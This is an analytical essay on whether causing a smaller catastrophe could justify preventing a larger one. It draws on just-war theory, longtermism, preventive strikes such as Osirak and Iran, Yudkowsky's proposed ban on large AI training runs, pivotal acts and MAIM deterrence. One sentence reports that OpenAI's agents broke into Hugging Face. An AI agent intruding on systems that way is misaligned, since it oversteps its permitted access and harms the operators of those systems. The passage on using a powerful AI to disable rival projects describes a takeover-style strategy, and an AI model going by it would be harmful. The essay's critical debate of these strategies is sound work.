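A defender of thresholds would have to decide how the threshold should change when an act kills many people. On what the encyclopedia calls a sliding scale, a greater wrong needs a greater justification. Suppose, for illustration, that an act must save a thousand people for each innocent person it kills. Veidt kills 3.5 million, so he would have to save 3.5 billion. The world had about 4.9 billion people in 1985, so his plan would pass only if the war would otherwise have killed more than two-thirds of humanity.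 A disaster that killed four billion people would have to save four trillion, or 500 times the number of people now alive.

Uncertainty makes the requirement still harder to meet. Deontologists have only recently begun to study how constraints apply when nobody knows what an act will do. One approach is to count expected lives. If a disaster lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, it would save an expected 800 million of today's eight billion people, so under the thousand-to-one rule it could kill no more than 800,000. Even COVID-19, which killed many times that number, did little to improve prevention, so it is hard to see how a smaller disaster would reduce the risk that much.

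The result changes if future people count. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the same 10-point reduction saves 10^15 lives on average. The thousand-to-one rule would then allow a trillion deaths, about 125 times the number of people alive. A threshold deontologist who counts future lives will therefore almost always agree with a consequentialist about extinction. To avoid this, the deontologist could say that killing someone wrongs that person, whereas nobody is wronged by never existing. This view is defensible, but many philosophers reject it because it seems to make preventing extinction much less important.

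### Supreme emergency

Governments sometimes claim that an emergency suspends the ordinary rules. The best-known attempt to say when this is true is Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer allows the rules to be suspended only in a *supreme emergency*, when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people.

Walzer's main example is the British decision to bomb German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, a Nazi victory seemed near, and Britain's only offensive weapon was its bombers, which could not hit anything much smaller than a city. According to a 1941 study, only a third of the planes that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of their aiming point. Walzer reluctantly concludes that leaders in that position could choose to kill innocent people, a "determinate crime", to prevent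 an "immeasurable evil". They had to look for alternatives first and take the best advice they could find. Even then, the people in the cities kept their rights, and the leaders who overrode those rights were guilty of a crime.

Walzer thinks the emergency that permitted Britain to bomb German cities had ended by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany. But the raids continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after that summer. In all, the bombing killed about 300,000 Germans.

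Winston Churchill had also claimed an emergency too early. At the end of 1939, before any major battle in the west, he cited one to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany received iron ore. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had learned of the British plans, invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply remained safe for the rest of the war. So even in the war that best supports the exception, leaders used it both before the danger was close and after it had passed.

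A catastrophe that may happen decades from now is serious but not close. A defender could reply that closeness is the wrong test, because with some technologies the last chance to prevent a disaster might come years before it, as Bostrom argued when he said that waiting for a demonstration could be fatal. This reply has some merit, since a doctor who can treat a disease only in its first week should not wait until the patient is dying.

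But people also have better evidence about a danger when it is close. In 1940 British leaders could see German armies across the Channel and knew which other measures they had tried. Someone who predicts extinction in 2070 doesn't know whether the danger is real, or what other people might do about it before then. A defender who replaces "imminent" with "last chance" would have to show that no later chance exists, which is extremely hard when decades remain. And since Walzer bases the exception on the survival and freedom of political communities, it would be strange to use it to justify a global collapse, which would destroy many of them.

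Walzer also mentions an argument much like the warning one. In a 1944 newspaper column, George Orwell suggested that bombing cities might make future wars less likely, because civilians who had supported war from a safe distance would now experience it. Walzer calls this "an apology after the fact" and doubts that it would lead anyone to begin bombing.

Other philosophers have tried to make the exception narrower or clearer. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts Walzer with just war theorists who would never allow attacks on civilians. Schwenkenbecher thinks that even terrorism could be justified to stop something like genocide, but only if it is a last resort, proportionate, and publicly declared. A staged disaster can't be publicly declared, because it depends on deceiving people about its cause, and Veidt even murders the people who helped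 him to keep the secret.

*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, considers whether one's enemies would have the same permission. This question is a problem for anyone who wants to justify causing a disaster to prevent a worse one. Suppose one group sincerely believes that advanced AI will kill everyone, and another believes that only advanced AI can save humanity from a coming plague. If sincerely believing in an existential danger is enough to justify causing a disaster, each group is permitted to cause one to stop the other.

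### The lesser evil

Philosophers who write about self-defense often use the term *lesser-evil justification*. It applies when someone harms people who have done nothing to lose their right to safety, in order to spare others a much greater harm. Turning the trolley is the usual example. The good has to outweigh the harm by a wide margin, and the margin is usually wider if the victims are used as a means of saving the others than if their deaths are a side effect. The person who acts must have no less harmful option, and may owe the victims compensation.

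This is probably the most promising justification for a setback, because it doesn't forbid every killing or require the danger to be seconds away. But it needs a reliable comparison between the two evils. The person at the switch can see five workers on one track and one on the other, while a planner would have to compare billions of fairly certain deaths with a larger catastrophe that might never happen, or that the setback might fail to prevent. The setback that barely passed the break-even condition raised the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unless future lives count for a great deal, that falls far short of the wide margin required.

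The duty to compensate is also nearly meaningless here. A government can pay farmers whose land it floods, but nobody can compensate the dead, and after a collapse there might be no institution left to pay their families.

### Smallpox inoculation in Boston

People sometimes accept a smaller danger to escape a larger one, and smallpox *inoculation* shows what can make that fair. Before vaccines existed, doctors put material from a smallpox sore into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. This gave the patient real smallpox, usually in a milder form, and protected survivors from catching it again.

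Zabdiel Boylston introduced the practice in Boston during the epidemic of 1721, at the urging of the minister Cotton Mather. The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives the results that he later published:

| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught smallpox naturally | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7% |
| Inoculated | 6 | 276 | 2.1% |

Natural smallpox killed 14.7% of the people who caught it, about seven times the death rate from inoculation, which was about 2.1%. But a healthy person might never catch smallpox, so inoculation was safer only if the chance of catching it was higher than about 14.5%. At that chance, the risk of dying without inoculation was also about 2.1%. Boston had roughly 11,000 people and more than half of them caught smallpox that year, so a typical resident who had not been inoculated had a nearly 8% risk of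 dying from it.

Opponents argued that doctors inoculated healthier people and left out pregnant women and the sick, which would make the treatment look safer than it was. Boylston may have been answering them when he stressed in the title of his book that he had inoculated people of all ages and constitutions. Some bias probably remained, but figures from England showed a similar difference, with about 13% dying of natural smallpox and 2% after inoculation.

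The important moral feature of inoculation is that the person who took the risk also got the protection. A deliberate catastrophe instead kills some people to protect survivors and people not yet born. The risk is also unlikely to fall evenly. Someone with savings, land and a second passport has a better chance of surviving a collapse than someone who depends on a city's water supply and a weekly wage.

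Even in Boston, some people bore a risk they had not accepted, because inoculated people could infect their neighbors with smallpox. This was one reason for the furious opposition. The first three patients couldn't give proper consent either. According to When and Where in Boston's *Smallpox Inoculations are first administered in Boston*, they were Boylston's six-year-old son, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's two-and-a-half-year-old son. The Town Meeting forbade Boylston to continue, but he went on anyway.

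A defender of drastic action could cite Boylston as a man who ignored his community and was right. But Boylston could have stopped if his first few patients had died, and he recorded his results so that others could check them. Most of his later patients, or their parents, could refuse, whereas the victims of a deliberate catastrophe would have no such choice. Veidt's plan depends on denying New Yorkers that choice.

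### Judging Veidt

Veidt has a better case than any real planner is likely to have. The war is close, it would probably kill most of the people his plan kills, and the plan works. The defense that appeals to the victims' own interests is strong, and a threshold deontologist might narrowly accept the plan. A deontologist who never allows people to be used as a means would still condemn him, and so would anyone who requires a public declaration.

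Many readers are horrified by what he does, but their reaction is imperfect evidence for a moral constraint. It is hard to imagine killing half of New York while fully believing that the plan will succeed, so some of the horror may come from doubt that it will. The comic encourages that doubt by ending with the diary of Rorschach, a vigilante who had uncovered part of the plot, in a newspaper office where an editor might publish it.

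The characters who discover the truth face a different choice from Veidt's. The New Yorkers are already dead, and exposing him could restart the war. All but Rorschach agree to stay silent. Someone can think their silence is right and still believe that Veidt should never have acted. Similarly, people may make good use of a real disaster, as safety campaigners did after the *Exxon Valdez*, without having any right to cause one.

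### Longtermists and rights

Longtermists have to take a position on this because they count so many future lives that the total could exceed almost any threshold. In a footnote to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in the French Revolution if the Revolution helped to bring about a more democratic world. They think not, because rules against such serious wrongs may be absolute or nearly so, and because there will almost always be another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. They say France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

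The claim about alternatives is a good practical answer, but it fails when no alternative exists. Their position then depends on the near-absolute rule, which the footnote presents as plausible without much argument. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* reports that they had earlier proposed a stronger principle, that constraints and personal freedoms tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. Someone planning a disaster could have quoted that principle in support. The 2021 version applies only where no serious constraint is involved.

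*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the newer principle extremely modest, because moderate deontologists already accept that high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints. That is true, but it gives little reassurance to anyone worried about atrocities. If every constraint can be overridden, an estimate of 10^16 future lives may be enough to override any of them.

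One objection is that tiny benefits to a huge number of people cannot add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one person. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to try to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the views rule out too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, yet may have had a duty to fight. But Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. The examples also don't involve killing innocent people, so they are a poor guide to deliberately causing a catastrophe.

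In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that naive calculations in favor of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when doing so would lead to the best outcome. He wants people to improve the future while respecting constraints against harming others.

Critics doubt that these limits will hold. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns that seeing current problems in terms of extinction can make them seem almost insignificant while "justifying almost anything" that improves humanity's odds of survival. Singer is a utilitarian, so he doesn't object to weighing lives against one another. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future. This policy would rule out a deliberate catastrophe without relying on rights.

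Torres used Häggström's imagined attack on Germany to argue against longtermism in Current Affairs, and told the magazine Farsight that placing a nearly infinite value on posterity can justify radical policies in the present. Crary (2023) finds longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity. If she is right, their outlook is dangerous even without an argument for killing, because people who have learned to see such deaths as minor will also underrate the harm of a disaster they cause.

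*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres misrepresents longtermism, and has a section on what the view cannot justify. The *Response to Torres* post accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom's writing but argues that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill avoid the same problems. The defenders are right that these philosophers do not currently support sacrificing people for the future.

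The protection against mass killing comes from the moral constraint, not from longtermism. Someone who is 90% sure that mass killing is always wrong can still justify it to herself if she multiplies the remaining 10% by 10^16 lives. Like Yudkowsky's rule against terrible means, the constraint works only if she treats it as a limit on what she may do.

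## Preventive war and attacks on a single technology

Someone who opposes causing a general collapse might still favor using force against one dangerous technology. The damage could be much smaller, and the rest of society could use the time gained. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, rather than an imminent one. Governments have debated such attacks since 1945 and carried out a few, so there is some evidence about how they turn out.

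### Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that an arms race would end in a war of annihilation, and he thought only a world government with its own armed force could prevent that. In October 1945 he proposed forming an American-led confederation and pressing the Soviet Union to join. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, quotes him as writing that if the Soviets still refused after time to reflect, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find." Seven weeks earlier he had written privately that an American war for world empire was the only thing that could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

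Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war from threatening war unless the other side gives way. He also distinguishes people who expect the threat to work from people who make it expecting it to fail. He finds that Russell never called for war outright. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favored a threat and said the Soviets would probably yield. He thought that if they did not, a war fought soon might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs.

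Russell was less hopeful in his private letters. On 24 November 1947 he told Albert Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one". Nine days later he told an audience in London that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. In May 1948, after Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, he wrote to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still recommended the threat. Perkins calls this position "morally offensive, if not indefensible", and finds it nowhere else in Russell's writing.

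In 1953 Russell dismissed the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war as "a Communist invention", but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was entirely true and that he did not repent. He added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." His main defense in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* is that he had thought Russia very likely to give way. Perkins objects that this describes Russell's public position before 1948 but not the letter to Marseille, and suspects that Russell blurred the difference to protect his standing as a leader of the peace movement. Blitz finds Russell's later accounts confused but does not think he was trying to hide anything. Blitz prefers to call Russell's policy a "conditional threat of war", and Perkins replied that he did not much mind what people called it.

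A threat's chance of success matters more than what the threat is called. A threat of war with an 80% chance of success carries a 20% chance of war, and making a threat that will probably fail is close to deciding to attack. Russell became less confident of success during 1948, but he did not reduce his demands accordingly in the letter to Marseille. Einstein also wanted a world government, but his plan was milder. He would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, set up the organization without it and kept trying to persuade it to join.

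### "Why not today?"

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first atomic bombs, went further than Russell. His best-known remark on the subject appears in *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), a Life magazine article published just after his death. The article reports that in 1950 he was saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly then asked why anyone would wait until five o'clock instead of one.

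Blair does not say who heard the remark, and von Neumann could no longer confirm it. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by 1950, so an attack then could have destroyed a small arsenal but not prevented the first bomb. Blair also says that soon after the Second World War, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. He reasoned that the world needed a single government, that Soviet communism made one impossible, and that war with Russia was therefore "not a question of whether but when".

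If war is certain and weapons are becoming more destructive, fighting early looks better than fighting late. The argument can hold even if war is not certain. Suppose a war in 1950 would have killed 20 million people and a war in the 1980s would have killed a billion. If the early war was sure to prevent the later one, it would have saved lives on average as long as the later war had more than a 2% chance of happening. But this calculation depends on the early war working. If it left a Soviet state determined to rearm and take revenge, it could have made the later war more likely, and then no estimate of the danger would justify it.

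### Why the United States refused

American officials doubted that an early war would work. According to Holloway, a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviets. Russell's short war was therefore probably never possible, even while only the United States had atomic bombs.

The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review completed in April 1950, considered war as one of four possible courses and recommended a large military buildup instead. Supporters of an attack said that the free world might be unable to mobilize except in wartime, which the review called "a powerful argument in the light of history". But it concluded that bombing would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. The result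 would be a long war that destroyed free institutions in the countries the United States wanted to protect.

The review also argued on moral and political grounds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". People elsewhere, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had tried hard enough for peace, which would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order after a victory. This objection applies to the main aim of Russell and von Neumann, who wanted war or the threat of it mainly as a way to world government. The review did allow the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

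Preventive war still had supporters. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks many scholars underestimate how strong its appeal was in those years. Perkins notes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks in the late 1940s, though having plans did not mean deciding to use them. HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* quotes George Lincoln, an Army planner, who thought that striking first might be desirable but was "not politically feasible under our system". His objection is weaker than a moral one because it depends on what the public will tolerate.

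In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became unbearable, duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Eleven months later a reporter asked him about preventive war. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, defined it as a quick police action to avoid "a terrific cataclysm of destruction later", and called it impossible. Any such war would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead, he said, and "that isn't preventive war; that is war." When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he said he had moral and political ones too, but saw no use in discussing them when the idea was already ridiculous.

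### What the Cold War can and cannot show

The Soviet Union built a huge arsenal but never fought a nuclear war with the United States before dissolving in 1991. Anyone who had been sure of war was wrong, and an attack based on that certainty would have killed millions of people to prevent a war that did not happen.

That outcome is weaker evidence of how great the danger was. Suppose someone in 1950 considered two estimates of the chance of a nuclear war by 1991, 95% and 20%, equally likely to be right. After four decades without a nuclear war, they should be only about 6% confident in the higher estimate, so the peace is strong evidence against von Neumann's certainty. But if the estimates had been 40% and 20%, they should still be about 43% confident that the chance had been 40%, which many people would find intolerable.

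Russell wrote in his autobiography that his critics did not consider the evils of the Cold War that his threat might have prevented, though he admitted that the threat's results remained hypothetical. Both superpowers came close to disaster more than once during the Cold War, but those near-disasters do not show that a threat of war in 1948 would have been safer.

The choices people saw in 1948 were incomplete. At Westminster School that November, Russell listed a war before the Soviets had the bomb, a worse war afterward, and submission. Perkins points out that he left out peaceful coexistence, although Russell himself had suggested in 1945 that an American-led alliance might make war less likely without a world government. People who argue for a preventive attack have to rule out every less harmful course, and even a logician as accomplished as Russell missed one.

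### Iraq after Osirak

Smaller attacks provide better evidence. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, which is one reason people have argued about the Osirak attack for more than forty years.

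Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the danger over the long term.

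Betts is harsher in *The Osirak fallacy* and finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's program. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar judgment by the political scientist Dan Reiter. It also quotes the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, which found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it had pushed the Iraqis into a more secret program to enrich uranium by the mid-1980s. Critics of the raid also doubt that the reactor was a serious threat. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, and if Iraq had been caught misusing it, suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel.

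On the other side, History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* argues that the strike delayed Iraq's nuclear development but did not persuade Saddam Hussein to give it up. By that account, Iraqi scientists had made progress on a weapon design but still lacked the material for its core when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the attack increased both the work Iraq had to do to build a bomb and the effort it made. The time a country needs is roughly the work divided by the effort. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the country's main nuclear site. If the extra effort was as productive as the original effort, the attack caused a delay only if the new route took more than ten times as much work. If the effort was only a third as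 productive, which fits Braut-Hegghammer's account of waste, the new route had to take a little over three times as much work. Nobody knows the real figures, or how hard Iraq would have tried if Israel had left the reactor alone.

The Modern War Institute article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term *preventive war paradox* for a military success that makes the attacker less safe in the long run. It suggests that Iraq might have ended up with a nuclear deterrent if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and given a coalition reason to attack him. After the war that followed, inspectors dismantled what was left of the nuclear program. So if the raid did delay the program, the delay proved useful because Saddam later made a mistake that Israel could not have planned on.

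Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Many people count the strike as a success, but the civil war that began four years later would have disrupted any program. Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003 after negotiations. *The Begin Doctrine*, a study from the Israeli research institute INSS, warns that less drastic solutions may appear with time and cites Libya as an example. It also lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks of attacking.

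### Iran

The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a program for a while, but that countries with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. Strikes can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had thousands of trained people and years of experience in enriching uranium. During the attacks, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that they might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. This was a prediction in an opinion column, but it rested on the same mechanism that Braut-Hegghammer had found in Iraq.

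Early estimates of the delay varied. A leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence put it at a few months, and soon afterward the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

Those estimates mostly covered buildings and machines. The agency calculated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard measure. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation and inspectors lost track of the material. A government that bombs a program under inspection may therefore set it back but lose its best way of finding out by how much. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, less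 than nine months after the first strikes, which suggests that neither believed the first strikes had solved the problem.

### Enforcing a ban on advanced AI

The best-known proposal to use force against AI came from Yudkowsky. In March 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to pause for six months, he wrote in Time that this was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track the specialized chips used for training, and if a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

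Yudkowsky was proposing that governments announce and enforce a rule, though some readers took this as a call for nuclear war. He would have regarded a nuclear exchange as a terrible side effect. His plan resembles Russell's ultimatum in that nobody would be attacked if every country complied, and it raises the same question of how likely the other side is to give way.

Whether enforcing the ban is justified depends heavily on the danger from AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that enforcement added two percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. That would cause 80 million more deaths on average. Counting only people now alive, the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point to save more lives than that. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone will easily accept that it could, but someone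 who puts the chance at 1% would have to reject the plan even if the ban removed the danger completely.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international treaty that places advanced chips under monitoring, and they suggest a limit on unmonitored chips as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They again treat force as a last resort, but they think other countries must be ready to use it if a country keeps building after diplomacy has failed, even if that country has nuclear weapons.

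Enforcing a treaty differs from sabotage by one government or group because a treaty can specify in advance what is forbidden, who examines the evidence, and how a suspected country can clear itself. Officials who order an attack can also be held to account. The unilateralist's curse is most dangerous when a saboteur makes these decisions alone and in secret, with no one to correct a mistake.

But the distinction gives less protection than it seems to when the target never signed. Attacking a country for breaking a promise it never made is a preventive attack, whatever the attackers call it. A large alliance can also be wrong about the facts. In 2003 the United States and its partners invaded Iraq over weapons programs that no longer existed, as the Duelfer investigation later confirmed. Chips are easier to count than secret laboratories, but a data center looks much the same from outside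 whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Inspectors could tell the difference, which is a strong reason to have them in place long before anyone discusses force.

### Pivotal acts

Before he put his hopes in a treaty, Yudkowsky argued that the first people to build a controllable advanced AI would have to act quickly, because somebody else would soon build an uncontrolled one. They would need to use their AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action that would greatly and lastingly reduce the danger. His usual example was destroying the world's advanced AI chips. He said this was not his actual plan, only an illustration of roughly how powerful the act would have to be. He thought gentler measures would be too weak to stop everyone else.

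Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, that intending such an act could increase the danger it is supposed to remove, long before anyone can carry it out. If a laboratory plans to shut down all the others by force, outsiders have good reason to distrust it, and regulators and other researchers will be less willing to cooperate on safety. Competitors who learn of the plan have a reason to race, since whoever finishes second will lose everything they have built. People in the laboratory who dislike the plan may leave, which would make the remaining staff more militant on average.

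Critch also questioned whether one group would need to act alone. He argued that an AI powerful enough to disable every competitor should also be able to help its owners demonstrate the danger, improve monitoring and give governments better ways to enforce a rule. Those governments could then decide whether to use force. In a later post, he recommended thinking about pivotal *processes*, in which many people and institutions reduce the danger together, because a good outcome does not have to come from one decisive act.

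Defenders reply that this relies on institutions that have often failed. Soares's argument about gain-of-function research supports them, since governments did very little for years after a pandemic had shown the stakes. Defenders also say that refusing to name a pivotal act does not remove the need for one, and that vague hopes about cooperation are harder to criticize than a definite plan. The second point has some force. But Critch's objection still holds even if governments are as slow as Soares fears, because a plan that makes competitors hurry also gives governments less time to improve. Any laboratory that carried out a pivotal act would also have to trust an untested machine with enormous power when a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

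### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Since every state would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

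They argue that the great powers are already in this position, because no rival could safely ignore such a bid and advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that states keep data centers away from cities, allow inspections, and make clear how they would escalate from spying to covert interference to open attack. The aim is to stop a reckless project with the least force that will work. The plan accepts some harm to prevent a larger one, but it can succeed without a catastrophe.

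The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Critics point out that under nuclear deterrence a country responds after it has been hit, and a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it would have to act first, based on a judgment about how far a rival's research has advanced. A breakthrough may be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. Critics also doubt that states could agree on a clear line between ordinary competition and a bid for dominance, or that sabotage would do more than delay the project and encourage the victim to hide the next one.

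Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of such cases, but also raise a false alarm in 5% of other years. An alarm then has only about a 27% chance of being right. A government that attacked after every alarm would attack three or four times for every time it needed to, and each attack would give the other side a grievance.

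Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such criticism later in 2025. They argued that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines, since nuclear powers have lived with ambiguous ones for decades. In their view, a serious risk of sabotage is enough to deter a state, even if sabotage is not certain. Large AI projects employ many people and use a lot of equipment, so rivals can learn much about them through espionage. They also thought that critics needed to offer something better, because states would race without deterrence.

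These replies are reasonable, and they are strongest as a case for slow, reversible interference at the lower end of the scale. They are less convincing about what happens when that interference fails. Iraq's response to the Osirak strike is one reason to expect that a damaged project would restart in secret with more money, and AI research is easier to move than a reactor. Supporters can answer that sabotage is meant to bring states to an agreement on inspections, and that it needs to delay a project only long enough to reach one. In that case, preventing the larger catastrophe depends mostly on the agreement, and the threat of sabotage is useful only if it makes states more willing to negotiate than to hide their projects.

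OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any government ordering it. A state that suffered a similar attack might reasonably suspect a rival of sabotage and respond in kind. A deterrence system that depends on judging intentions correctly becomes more fragile when machines can start an attack that nobody intended.

### Attacks on AI companies

A few people have threatened or attacked AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in their offices after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to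 prosecutors, he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, condemned the attack. The suspect had posted in its online chat group, so it had to explain that he held no position in the organization. Some people in the industry blamed those who warn about extinction for encouraging violence, and Altman asked for calmer language. The attack did not stop OpenAI's work, but it made peaceful campaigners spend time answering for a stranger, as one would expect from Critch's argument about distrust.

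Yudkowsky has said repeatedly that individuals should not attack AI researchers or companies, partly because many companies in several countries are doing the same work. Injuring one person or closing one office would leave the rest to continue, while making a treaty harder to win. This is consistent with his willingness to see governments bomb a data center, though some critics find the two hard to reconcile. A public law that applies to everyone could stop the whole field, which an arsonist could not do. But a reader who believes that everyone is about to die and that governments won't act may no longer care about that difference. People who publish such warnings therefore have good reason to state the rule against private violence as firmly as they state the danger.

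## Other ways of trading one catastrophic risk against another

Governments use many safety measures that carry some danger of their own. A defender of deliberate catastrophe could say that causing a small disaster is only an extreme example of such a measure. If so, it has to be compared with the others, and the fourth premise is true only if none of them would prevent the larger catastrophe with less harm.

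### Risks created by reducing risk

By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) calls the danger people want to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger they create in doing so a *countervailing risk*. A choice between the two is a *risk–risk trade-off*, the subject of Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995).

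Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the passenger could do better on both counts, and Wiener calls this kind of improvement "risk-superior". Someone who wants to cause a disaster to prevent a larger one has to show that it would work and that no such improvement is available.

Countervailing risks are easy to neglect because, according to Wiener, agencies have narrow responsibilities, people notice some hazards more than others, vocal interest groups distort decisions, and studying side effects costs money. A person who fears one catastrophe above all others is likely to neglect countervailing risks too. Wiener still thinks risk regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm, so side effects are no reason to do nothing.

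Turchin offers a checklist for comparing plans against global catastrophe. It covers how likely a plan is to succeed, whether it would stop other plans from working (its opportunity cost), and whether it could itself cause a global catastrophe. It also covers how many people the plan would kill, how long it would take, how much it would cost, and how strong the proof is that it would work. Turchin treats deaths only as affecting whether leaders will adopt a plan, but the list is more useful if they also count against the plan itself.

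### Nuclear explosives for asteroids

If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a nuclear explosion might push it off course. But governments that keep nuclear explosives for this purpose could also use them in a war. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, finds that the explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, because other methods could handle the rest. In 2022, for example, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

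The effect on war is harder to judge, because nuclear weapons make wars more destructive but may also deter them. In GCRI's summary of the paper, Baum says he reached no definite conclusion. He judges, with low confidence, that a nuclear deflection program would increase the total risk.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to be confident. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometers wide will hit the Earth in the next century at about one in 120,000, or one in 12 million a year. Suppose that an equally harmful nuclear war has a 0.5% chance each year. Even if the explosives removed the whole asteroid risk, keeping them would do more harm than good if it made war more likely by more than one part in 60,000. Nobody can detect such a small change, or rule out an equally small change in the other direction.

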